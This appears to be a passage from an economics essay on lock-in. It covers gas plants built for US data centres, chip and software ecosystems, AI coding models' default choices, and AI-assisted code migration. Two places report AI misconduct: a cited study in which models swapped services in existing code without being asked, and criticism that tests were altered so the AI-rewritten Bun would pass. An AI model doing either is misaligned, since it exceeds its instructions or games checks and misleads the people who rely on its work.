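A power plant is *behind the meter* if it supplies a customer directly, not through the public grid. The best-documented count of such plants at American data centres comes from Cleanview, a firm that checks permits and company filings against satellite images. In February 2026 its report *Bypassing the Grid* listed 46 data centres with plans to generate 56 gigawatts (GW) of their own power. One gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 American homes. By the middle of the year, an updated *Bypassing the Grid* by Cleanview's chief executive,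 Michael Thomas, listed 59 data centres and about 90 GW of planned power. In August Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* gave Cleanview's total as 97 GW. The latest addition, a 7.5 GW plant for Amazon in Texas, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

MIT Technology Review reported more than 100 gas plants with over 115 GW of capacity as of October, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). This figure is more recent than Cleanview's and counts plants rather than data centres. A broader count by Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, was 189 GW by the end of June, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026).

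Nearly all of this is still on paper, as Thomas's mid-2026 figures show.

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2% |

Elon Musk's company xAI owned or leased three-quarters of the operating capacity, at its two Colossus sites near Memphis. The construction figure covers only power plants that workers had begun to build. Thomas gets 7.8 GW if he includes every plant on a campus where any work has started.

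Cleanview's newest figures, which MIT Technology Review published in November, are 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, equal to about 4 and 14 per cent of the 115 GW of plans. In June Thomas had expected only about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026, and thought the total could be as low as 5 GW at the end of 2027 if permits were slow. Unless Cleanview has changed its definitions, companies are building faster than it expected.

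Most of the remainder may never be built. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Fermi America project once announced as the world's largest of its kind. The company had no tenant and so could not raise money, and as a result satellite images had shown no noticeable work at the site for months. According to IBTimes UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects*, two-thirds of the projects that Global Energy Monitor tracked had no confirmed turbine manufacturer, and developers often sought power for the same data centre from several sources. S&P Global expects on-site plants in North America to serve 22 to 32 GW of data-centre demand by the end of the decade, which is a large amount but a fraction of what developers have announced.

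### Why firms pay more for dirtier power

On-site gas usually costs more than grid power. In *Buying Time, Burning Gas*, the economist Meredith Fowlie (2026) cites estimates of $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour for on-site gas, against $90 to $95 for the grid. But a grid connection can take four to seven years, while xAI reportedly got its first Memphis site running in 122 days by generating its own power.

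The premium for on-site power is small compared with a data centre's revenue. A constant load of one megawatt uses 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, so on-site power adds about $44,000 to $660,000 to its annual cost. Thomas estimates that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. Much of that money goes on chips and buildings, but even the highest premium is about 6 per cent of revenue, and the alternative is to earn nothing for several years.

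Fowlie argues that this is weak evidence of what the speed is worth to anyone else. When firms race to be first, much of the winner's gain is profit that rivals would otherwise have made. Society gains only by getting the technology a little sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month lead is worth $10 billion to the firm that wins it, and that $8 billion of this comes out of its rivals' profits, so society gains $2 billion. Going off the grid costs the firm an extra $1 billion and causes $3 billion of pollution damage. Economists usually recommend charging a polluter for the damage. But the firm would pay the $3 billion charge and build anyway, because its total extra cost of $4 billion is less than the $10 billion it expects to gain. Society would lose $4 billion in extra costs and pollution to gain $2 billion. To deter the firm, the charge would have to exceed $9 billion,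 three times the damage. In late September 2026, New Jersey fined the developer DataOne $1.1 million after satellite pictures revealed 62 gas generators at its data centre, an amount that a single megawatt of AI computing earns in about five weeks on Thomas's estimate.

The argument depends on how much customers gain. If they gained another $5 billion from having the technology six months earlier, the total gain in the example would be $7 billion and the gas plant would be worth its cost. Gui and Dai assume large gains of this kind, $1.88 for the whole economy for every dollar of the developer's profit. Fowlie gives a good reason not to treat a firm's willingness to pay as a measure of social value, but she doesn't estimate these gains, so how much the speed is worth remains an open question.

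The hurry also determines which machines firms buy. The most efficient gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, use their waste heat to generate more power, but the large turbines for them are reportedly on back order into the 2030s. Developers have instead bought truck-mounted generators, piston engines and turbines derived from jet engines, which burn more gas for the same power. They avoid solar power with batteries even in West Texas, where land is cheap and sunshine plentiful. Fowlie guesses that this is because the parts can be slow to arrive and a solar farm is hard to move to the next site.

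### Why more clean power may not be enough

Gui and Dai use a model to work out when building more renewable power would solve the problem. A government first decides how much renewable supply, *y*, to make available to an AI developer. The developer then chooses a level of AI capability, *x*, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods can achieve. Customers will pay θ*x*^λ for that capability, which requires *k*·*x*^(1+α) of energy. Renewable energy costs the developer less than fossil energy but is limited to *y*, so the developer uses all of it before buying fossil power.

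The outcome depends mainly on whether value or energy use grows faster as capability rises. Gui and Dai estimate α at 1.467, so doubling capability takes about 5.5 times as much energy. In their United States case, λ is 3.46 and doubling capability makes the AI 11 times as valuable. If going slightly beyond its renewable supply is profitable for the developer, then so is going all the way to the frontier on fossil power. In their European Union case, λ is 1.98 and the value only quadruples. Energy costs then limit how far the developer goes, and additional renewable power mostly replaces fossil power.

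Fossil use persists in the first case if two further conditions hold. Frontier AI must be valuable enough to justify the cost of powering it, and the last unit of renewable supply must cost more than it is worth:

V′(*k*) > η(*c*_f − *c*_r) + (1 − *b*)·*e*_f·ξ.

The left side is the cost of adding that last unit. The right side is the saving from replacing fossil energy at price *c*_f with renewable energy at price *c*_r, scaled up by the wider economic gain η, plus the climate damage avoided. That damage is the emissions per unit, *e*_f, times the weight ξ that the government gives them, reduced by the share *b*. AI at the frontier prevents this share of the damage by helping people adapt, for instance through better forecasts.

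With the American figures, the left side is about $470 per megawatt-hour and the right side about $84. The government stops far short, and renewable contracts meet only 0.6 per cent of AI's demand. Gui and Dai call this outcome an *adaptation trap*. A worse climate makes AI more useful for adaptation, which strengthens the case for running it at the frontier even on fossil power. The fossil price would have to rise by 284 per cent before renewable supply affected how far the developer scales, which is consistent with Fowlie's point about weak penalties.

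The $470 figure is somewhat doubtful. It is more than nine times the $50 that developers in the same case can pay for renewable power, and Gui and Dai took the rate at which costs rise from four large solar projects in China. They estimated λ from three years of data per region, and they find that estimating it by other methods does not change the result for the American case but can reverse the result for the European one.

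The model also covers a single period, so it leaves out power plants inherited from earlier periods, and its fossil power comes from the grid rather than from on-site gas. It explains why fossil use might persist when clean power is cheap to buy but expensive to expand. We can't use it to judge whether people in 2040 will find it hard to stop using gas.

### How much carbon dioxide?

Estimates of emissions from on-site gas plants multiply their capacity by the hours they run and by the carbon dioxide released per megawatt-hour. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, count 126 GW at 99 proposed plants, and assume that the plants run at 60 per cent of capacity and burn gas at the rate of a typical single-cycle turbine, which wastes its exhaust heat. On those assumptions, the plants would emit 318 million tonnes a year, equal to about a fifth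 of the American power industry's emissions. If they ran constantly at full capacity, the figure would be about a third.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that emissions will reach 345 million tonnes a year by 2035 if companies build every planned plant, Newsroom America reports. The same data centres would also have caused emissions on the grid, so going off-grid adds 152 million tonnes. The 345 million figure is the right one for judging the AI buildout as a whole, while the 152 million figure is right for judging the decision to go off-grid rather than wait for a connection.

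Both assume that every project goes ahead. At Day and Chediak's rate of about 2.5 million tonnes per gigawatt, the 22 to 32 GW that S&P Global expects would emit 55 to 80 million tonnes, or 4 to 5 per cent of the American power industry's total. That would still be two to three times the 25.7 million tonnes that Harvard researchers estimated for 403 large data centres in the year to April 2025 (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*).

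Will Alpine, Holly Alpine and colleagues (2026) made a much larger estimate, of the extra emissions if AI helps companies find and extract oil and gas more cheaply. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* explains that they converted forecasts of AI's effects on fossil and renewable energy into productivity gains and ran them through a model of the economy. They estimated that emissions would rise by 470 million to 1.8 billion tonnes a year worldwide, or 1.2 to 4.8 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2024. To cancel that increase, AI would have to improve renewable energy four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas.

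In a model reported in Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil* (2026), emissions fell only in scenarios where AI gave fossil producers no gain. The Alpines, who built the model, are former Microsoft employees who now campaign on this issue. Their model leaves out any breakthrough that AI might bring in fusion or long-term energy storage, and its result depends heavily on how much AI helps each industry, which nobody knows yet. If they are right, AI may prolong the use of fossil fuels more through lower prices for everyone than through the plants beside data centres.

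### What wears out and what may stay

Some companies intend their gas plants as a stopgap. Vantage Data Centers runs a site in Virginia on eight turbines and plans to connect it to the grid eventually. In El Paso, 813 small generators will supply a Meta data centre off-grid for five years, after which the local utility may connect the generators to its network.

When the grid connection arrives, though, the company will already have paid for its turbines. Suppose, again with invented figures, that on-site power costs $130 per megawatt-hour, of which $60 is for fuel and upkeep. Before building, the company would have preferred grid power at $92, had it been available. Now it compares that $92 with only the $60 for fuel and upkeep, so it keeps burning gas. Durable equipment ordinarily stays in use for this reason, and a temporary gas supply can become permanent as a result.

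A buyer for the turbines could change that. If another site would pay the equivalent of $40 per megawatt-hour for them, keeping them costs $100 once the lost sale is counted, and the company would do better to sell them and connect to the grid. Such a market is starting to form. SemiAnalysis reports that developers are reselling turbines from failed projects, and xAI has already moved some to its second site. However, a sale ends only the first site's reliance on gas, because the buyer will burn gas elsewhere.

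Cheaper renewable power would help more. According to Gui and Dai, renewable contracts that match a customer's demand in 80 per cent of hours cost about $50 per megawatt-hour in America. That would undercut even the running costs in this example, though the data centre would still need a grid connection and a supply for the remaining hours. Energy Innovation, a research group that favours clean energy, finds that renewables and storage could meet rising demand reliably and more cheaply than gas. As their costs fall, existing gas plants become easier to replace.

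Unlike a railway, a data centre can also stop using gas without waiting for its neighbours, so on-site turbines by themselves are a weak case of lock-in as economists use the term. The computing hardware will need replacing too, probably sooner than the turbines. But everything around the turbines could still keep gas in use.

Contracts are the most definite commitment. Meta's deal for two plants in Ohio runs for ten years. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) links to a 20-year agreement for Chevron to supply a Microsoft data centre in West Texas. A contract of that length can outlast several generations of chips, but it eventually expires.

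Pipelines and sites can outlast the contracts. Once one customer has paid for a pipeline, another customer nearby may need only a short connection, so each gas plant makes the next one cheaper. This is a local increasing return to adoption. A site with a gas supply, an air permit and a finished data centre also remains attractive to whoever takes it over.

States have both helped and hindered gas plants for data centres. Ohio approves on-site plants within 45 days without a public hearing, and New Mexico lets private power networks bypass its renewable energy requirements. But New Mexico also blocked the pipeline for a 2.45 GW project for OpenAI and Oracle. According to ABC News' *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting* (2026), Michigan gives large data centres a sales tax exemption only if they reach 90 per cent clean energy within six years, while Minnesota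 and Oregon have told regulators to keep the supply to data centres in line with the states' climate goals. Under Unruh's theory, lock-in requires rules that reinforce the plants, and so far only some states have them.

The case for carbon lock-in is stronger on the public grid. Utilities build large plants that cannot be moved, and they normally recover the cost from their customers over decades. For a single Meta data centre in Louisiana, the local utility increased the number of gas plants it planned from three to ten, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review reports AI data center boom* (2026). In August 2026, PJM, the largest American grid operator, accepted proposals for more than 200 GW of new plants, and nearly half of that was gas. If companies built all of it, the fossil share of PJM's power would rise from 61 to 67 per cent.

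Much of this is still undecided. Rhodium Group finds that higher demand from data centres changes grid capacity very little before 2030 and more through the 2030s, and it expects the mix to depend on the cost of clean technology and fuel by then. Utilities therefore have a few years in which changing their plans would cost less than closing gas plants later.

Later generations cannot reverse the emissions as easily, since part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for many centuries. BloombergNEF's figure implies that the planned on-site plants would emit about 3.5 billion tonnes if companies built them all and ran them for ten years. The world's energy use currently emits that much in about a month.

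## Are chips, model designs and software becoming hard to replace?

Companies replace AI chips much sooner than they replace power stations or pipelines, so if computing is locked in, old equipment is probably not the reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips in place at the start of a year make up 30 per cent of total capacity by the end of it, and 9 per cent a year later. A new kind of chip that supplied half of all new capacity would provide 45 per cent of the total within two years. Anything that keeps users on one design therefore has to carry over from each generation of machines to the next, as Stephenson's railway gauge did.

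### Chips and the programs written for them

Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), which originally drew the images in video games but also suit AI because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a free set of tools for writing general programs for these chips. Nvidia designed CUDA for its own chips only, so every program written with it makes an Nvidia chip more useful to the next buyer, and every buyer gives programmers another reason to use CUDA. This is the network effect that Katz and Shapiro described for computers and their software, with Nvidia as the sponsor.

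According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips still provide over 60 per cent of AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Yet it also finds that Google held more of this capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its own chips, TPUs, which do not use Nvidia's CUDA software. How fast Nvidia's share has fallen is harder to judge, because Epoch AI has counted TPUs only since 2023, so its earlier figures overstate Nvidia's share.

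The leading laboratories have at least partly left CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. That month, OpenAI agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's rival AMD and to develop its own with Broadcom. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, also plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

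Large companies can switch chips more easily because the cost of rewriting software is mostly fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving to a new chip costs $200 million in programming and that the chip does the same work for 20 per cent less. A company that spends $10 billion on chips would save $2 billion, but one that spends $100 million would save only $20 million, far less than the programming costs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of AI computing capacity, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, so most capacity belongs to companies that can afford to switch.

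Many smaller users write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that works as a kind of converter because it can run on several makers' chips. This makes switching chips easier, though programmers often have to redo the parts they tuned for speed. CUDA probably still locks in many small laboratories, but it has not locked in the companies that build the largest models.

### Research ideas that suit the machines

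Developers who leave Nvidia are still committed to methods that rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, because the main rival chips are good at the same operation. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did not take off until people began training them on GPUs decades later. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, Hooker writes, another team did the same with two such cores and four GPUs.

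The transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use, also suits GPUs. Earlier language models read a text one word at a time, which left most of a GPU idle. During training, a transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so it uses more of the chip. As transformers spread, programmers wrote faster code for them, and in 2022 Nvidia announced a chip with circuits designed for them. Both made transformers cheaper to run, which attracted more users.

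A rival design can therefore lose to the transformer even if it needs fewer calculations. If it needs half as many but today's chips do them at a fifth of the speed, it takes two and a half times as long. A researcher with a fixed budget will choose the transformer, and nobody will improve the rival.

Transformers are inefficient on long texts, which gives rival designs a chance to compete. When a text doubles in length, the number of comparisons between words quadruples. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, so their work grows only in proportion to the text. The best-known of them, Mamba, appeared in 2023. Its designers reworked it the next year to use the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits, which made it several times faster. This fits Hooker's argument, since they had to adapt the new design to existing hardware.

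Several companies now combine the two designs. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear replaced the transformer's full comparison of words with a running summary that takes less computation in three out of four layers, and IBM and Nvidia released hybrids with Mamba layers. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which had released a hybrid earlier that year, went back to full comparison for its next model because it found that the hybrid did worse on some complex reasoning and that the software for such designs was less mature. The software gap is an example of increasing returns, but the weaker reasoning suggests that transformers also persist because they perform better.

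Diffusion language models draft many words at once and then refine them, which can be much faster than writing one word after another. Google showed an experimental one in 2025, and the start-up Inception sells another. Most still use a transformer to do the refining, so they suit the same chips as word-by-word models.

Hooker's mechanism is well documented, but nobody has observed a better design that lost because of it. Identifying one would require a rival design that had received comparable chips, money and years of work, as it would for the light-water reactor. Companies also train new models often and can reconsider the design each time, which is how they came to adopt the hybrids.

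### Which languages and libraries AI uses

Programming languages have increasing returns because their users write libraries (collections of ready-made code) for one another. AI could strengthen this effect, because models learn from existing code and so may write better code in popular languages. Programmers who rely on AI would then choose those languages and produce more code for later models to learn from.

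Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They asked each model to write the initial code for five projects, such as a trading platform, without telling it which programming language to use. Python is usually too slow for these projects, but it was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58 per cent. No model ever used Rust, a newer language designed for speed and safety. When the researchers asked which language was best for each project, the models' first recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of the 40 cases. For web servers in Python, 88 per cent of answers used the older library Flask and 9 per cent used FastAPI, which was gaining followers faster.

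Models also wrote better code in popular languages. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. The best, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8 per cent on the first attempt in Python, but 24.3 per cent in Erlang and 20.8 per cent in Racket, two languages with few users. In a test on larger programs, those built with popular combinations of tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those built with niche combinations often needed five to ten.

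These gaps may be smaller now. Most failures in the rarer languages were errors that a computer detects before running the program. A coding agent, an AI system that edits and tests code over many steps, can read the error message and try again. It can also study an unfamiliar library. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 51.4 per cent of tasks at a low effort setting, where it read 2 of the library's files, and 84.5 per cent at a high setting, where it read 15.

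Programmers' behaviour matters more than test scores. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compared projects started after August 2025 with older ones on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. At least 72 per cent of the new projects showed signs of coding agents, against 26 per cent of the older ones. The table compares the programming languages of these agent-using projects with DeepSeek-V3's scores from Gu and colleagues.

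| Language | Puzzles solved by DeepSeek-V3 | Share of older projects | Share of new projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8% | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Java | 79.4% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| C++ | 78.8% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Go | 76.8% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| JavaScript | 75.7% | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| Rust | 71.2% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

Java's share fell by more than three-quarters, while Rust's doubled. Java should have done about as well as Python if AI simply favoured the languages it writes best. Robbes and colleagues suggest that Rust suits agents because its tools check code strictly and report mistakes in detail. The group's earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), found that agent use was not especially concentrated in the most popular languages. The comparison between new and old projects is rough, because many of the new ones are tools for AI agents, and new projects would differ from old ones anyway. Still,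 Python and JavaScript also gained, so AI may be helping some popular languages without protecting all of them.

Newer models also depend less on other people's tools. For *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the company Amplifying gave successive Claude models requests such as "add caching" (keeping recent results at hand for reuse) without naming a product. The older Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code in 11 per cent of cases, and Fable 5 did so in 21.4 per cent. The most common choice changed in 6 of 19 categories. But GitHub Actions, a service for testing and releasing software, rose from 94 to 100 per cent of choices in its category, and the payment company Stripe from 91 to 100 per cent. Amplifying sells this kind of test to software vendors, and the results in some categories rest on only about 20 choices, but the pattern makes sense because a capable model can write a replacement for a simple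 tool in minutes but can't create a payment network by writing code.

### Defaults that nobody chose

AI can also spread a habit among people who never thought about it. Programs that use random numbers often start from a "seed", a number that lets others repeat the result. Almost any value will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to programming contests. The share of seeded entries that used 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9 per cent in May 2026. The wording of the code also became more alike, but Burtch found no clear narrowing in how people solved the problems. He thinks this is because contestants choose the method themselves and leave the details to AI. If so, methods could converge too once people leave more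 of the choice to AI.

Agents also tend to keep what a project already uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that 29.5 per cent of agents' proposed changes imported a library, but only 1.3 per cent added a new one to the project. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested four agents on small choices, such as whether to store an identifier as a number or as text. When all the existing code went against an agent's usual choice, the agent followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions told the agents to follow existing conventions, so this result partly reflects obedience. In a further test, two of the agents adopted a new style in 59 of 60 trials when a written rule overrode the old code, in 38 of 60 when they were shown an example of the new style, and in none of 60 when they had no guidance.

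One sentence can therefore end this kind of persistence, at least in new code, but only if someone knows there was a choice. Programmers who inherit a large program, and the agents that maintain it, may have no record of why its authors built it that way.

Companies could use such defaults to steer people towards their own products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured certain cloud companies and sometimes replaced services in existing code without being asked. An AI developer that steered customers this way would be a sponsor with an unusual advantage, because customers might not notice that the model had chosen for them.

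According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot together have more than 80 per cent of the market for coding agents, and a winner-takes-all pattern may be emerging. But the leaders' positions can change quickly. In the older projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, Claude Code was only slightly ahead of Copilot, while in the new ones it was three times as common. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that as AI produces more software, control over the means of producing it becomes strategically important. This forecast is reasonable, because people who can cheaply replace any one program may still depend on the few companies whose AI writes the replacements.

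### Connecting agents to other programs

AI agents need access to calendars, databases and other tools. Without a common standard, connecting 20 AI applications to 500 tools would take up to 20 × 500 = 10,000 separate connections. With a common standard, each application and tool has to implement it only once, for a total of 520 implementations. The standard becomes more useful to application developers as more tools support it, and to tool developers as more applications do.

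Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 and let anyone use it for free. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would too. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation, set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Katz and Shapiro's model suggests that OpenAI, which had far more users, would resist a smaller rival's standard. OpenAI may have joined because tool makers were already supporting MCP, and because an open standard gave Anthropic little power over OpenAI.

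MCP has spread much as a railway gauge does, but it should be easier to replace. Supporting it usually means adding a thin layer of code to a program that already works, and a company can support a second standard alongside it. Switching between agents is also becoming easier because many projects now keep their instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which different companies' agents can read. Among the new projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, these general-purpose files were the second most common sign of agent use, after signs of Claude Code.

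### Habits of research and checking

Scientists also put training, software and years of practice into their methods. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that AI could make them less willing to leave a method by making it more productive, because they would give up more results by spending time on anything else. He believes, without giving measurements, that most AI research in science now works this way, for instance by speeding up drug discovery within existing models of molecules.

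Whether he is right depends on what else AI speeds up. A laboratory might get 10 results a year from its present method and 15 from a new one that takes three years to learn. If it switched, it would lose 30 results during those three years and then gain 5 a year, so it would take another six years to make up the loss.

| Effect of AI | Results lost while learning | Yearly gain afterwards | Years to recover |
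|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Triples output from the old method only | 90 | −15 | Never |
| Triples output from both methods | 90 | 15 | 6 |
| Triples both and cuts learning to one year | 30 | 15 | 2 |

AI strengthens lock-in if it helps the old method more than the new one, and weakens it if it also makes new methods faster to learn. The old method has an advantage because more data and software exist for it. But Mabrok points out that AI's training data also covers methods that scientists abandoned, such as a nineteenth-century form of algebra that can replace several separate tools in physics, and that AI could match these methods to unsolved problems. He adds that AI has no career or professional training to protect. However, the models that recommended other languages then wrote Python, which suggests that AI can pick up people's habits along with their knowledge.

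People may also lose the habit of checking AI's work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes careful users who stop checking because colleagues who don't check produce more. It models this in two ways, which call for different remedies.

In the version based on Arthur's equation, delegating without checks becomes attractive only when enough others do it. Suppose that in a group of 100, a careful worker gets a payoff of 11, while a worker who delegates gets 10 + 0.03*n*, where *n* is the number who delegate. Nobody gains by going first, but once 34 people delegate, everyone else follows. Each worker then gets 13 and has no reason to switch back, so any loss of quality falls on whoever relies on the work.

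The other version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains by delegating, no matter what the others do, but all would be better off if they all checked. An agreement to resume checking would not last, because each person would gain by breaking it. Employers or regulators would have to require checks or make people disclose how they had used AI. The paper also describes a middle outcome, in which enough careful users remain to keep checking from disappearing.

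Both versions are models that assume quality suffers. If AI makes fewer mistakes than the people who would have checked it, quality could rise instead. An employer could test this by having experts recheck a random sample of work each year and comparing the error rate with the share of work that nobody checked.

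## Would faster development leave later generations fewer options?

In Arthur's race between two technologies, faster adoption could lock in the market before people work out which technology they want society to keep. In the earlier example, the next buyer is equally likely to prefer A or B, and the market locks in once either is 20 buyers ahead. Suppose people need ten years to decide. By then, there will have been 100 purchases if 10 buyers arrive each year, or 1,000 if 100 arrive each year.

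Until one technology reaches the barrier, each purchase is like a coin toss. For A to be at least 20 ahead after 100 purchases, at least 60 buyers must have chosen it, which has a 2.8 per cent chance. A could also have reached a lead of 20 earlier and, if the tosses had continued, finished with a smaller lead or behind. From a lead of 20, a fall is exactly as likely as an equal rise, so the chance of this is the same as the chance of finishing more than 20 ahead, which is 1.8 per cent. A's total chance of reaching the barrier within 100 purchases is therefore 4.6 per cent. B has the same chance, so about 91 per cent of the time neither has reached it by then.

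For longer races, the chance that the race is still open after *n* purchases is close to

(4/π) × [cos(π/40)]^*n*.

| Buyers each year | Purchases in ten years | Chance that the race is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 30 | 300 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. In a real market, the barriers might be much further away, or returns might stop rising before either technology reaches them. The model's result depends on how many people buy before the others have made up their minds, so it also matters how fast people think. If AI helped them reach in one year the conclusions that would otherwise take ten, a market with 100 buyers a year would still be open 91 per cent of the time.

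People also need to know what each technology does. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples of this dilemma is an early British commission that thought the motor car's worst problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

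Faster adoption means a technology becomes expensive to change sooner. It also reveals some of the technology's effects sooner, but not all of them. A defect that harms one user in 10,000 each year will show up quickly among a million users. But one year of use, even by a million people, cannot show how ten years of learning from an AI tutor affects a child. People are most likely to miss slow effects like these during a rapid buildout.

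### Reasons to expect the opposite

Faster markets can also correct a mistake sooner. Suppose A locks in at the 400th purchase and leads B by 620 purchases by the 1,000th. To make the choice between A and B open again, a government would have to subsidise 600 purchases of B in a row, at an average of about 32 each, compared with a buyer's payoff from A of about 90. That would take 60 years with 10 buyers a year, but 6 years with 100.

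New inventions may also displace a standard before anyone needs to subsidise its rival. If faster research reopens the choice every two years instead of every twenty, people who have just made up their minds wait an average of one year for the next chance instead of ten. VHS beat Betamax and then gave way to the DVD. But QWERTY survived the change from typewriters to computers because typists took their skills with them. Rapid invention is therefore more likely to remove a standard tied to one kind of machine than a standard that people carry over to the next.

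Public resistance might also slow a buildout. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to forecasts in which AI gradually takes over society while people look on. He expects organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and when American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so such resistance is hard to rely on. Resistance could also create new commitments, since workers and firms that depend on AI would organise to defend it.

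### How cheaply can AI convert old software?

The best evidence that AI can lower switching costs comes from software. Jarred Sumner started Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in a language called Zig. Zig left programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes caused leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes automatically, but Sumner thought that rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers about a year. He writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for such a project.

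In May 2026, Sumner had AI rewrite Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the cost as about $165,000 for 535,496 lines of Zig, or roughly 31 cents a line. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, at least two others looked for errors, and another made corrections. The copies could check the result against about 60,000 tests containing more than a million separate checks. The tests were in a third language, so they worked the same way for the old program and the new one.

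The new version broke 19 things that were known to have worked before, and the team has since fixed them. heise's *AI Porting* reports criticism that some old tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass, and that the code often used a keyword that switches off some of Rust's protections. Sumner replies that no tests were skipped or deleted, though this does not rule out changes to them. He also says that about 4 per cent of the code is in blocks marked with that keyword. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he used a model that was not yet on sale. Even so, people could use the converted program, and he would never have attempted the conversion without AI.

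Andreas Kling's port of part of the Ladybird web browser to Rust also depended on good tests. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, quotes him as saying he started with fairly self-contained parts that already had extensive tests, and decided himself what to convert.

AI did much worse when it had to work alone and make no mistakes. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 6 to 30 hours to convert each of 20 complete programs, for example from C to Rust. Of 520 attempts, 340 actually replaced the old technology, 88 of those also passed every fixed test, and only 28 of those survived a further search for errors by six other AI agents. For 13 of the programs, no attempt succeeded. Models scored 31.4 out of 100 at replacing the tools that assemble a program and 5.6 at changing its language.

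This test is very strict, since one wrong result out of thousands means failure. Of the 340 real conversions, 58 per cent passed at least 99 per cent of the fixed tests. Bun, with its 19 regressions, would probably have failed too, yet its owners were happy to correct the errors and keep the new version. A company can do this much more safely with a web tool than with software that controls a power station.

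Large organisations also struggle to get people to accept the changes. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to modernise thousands of programs. AI helped produce 2,333 proposed changes. At least two months later, the teams responsible for the programs had accepted only 729 and had not decided on most of the rest. Reviewing, testing and installing the changes took more effort than producing them.

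The acceptance rate was 34 per cent for a group of similar programs in which Bloomberg could test a change before asking anyone to look at it. It was 10.5 per cent for a second group, in which a change could pass every check and still fail when the team ran the program. Bloomberg estimated that the accepted changes still saved well over a thousand days of work that would otherwise have waited in a queue.

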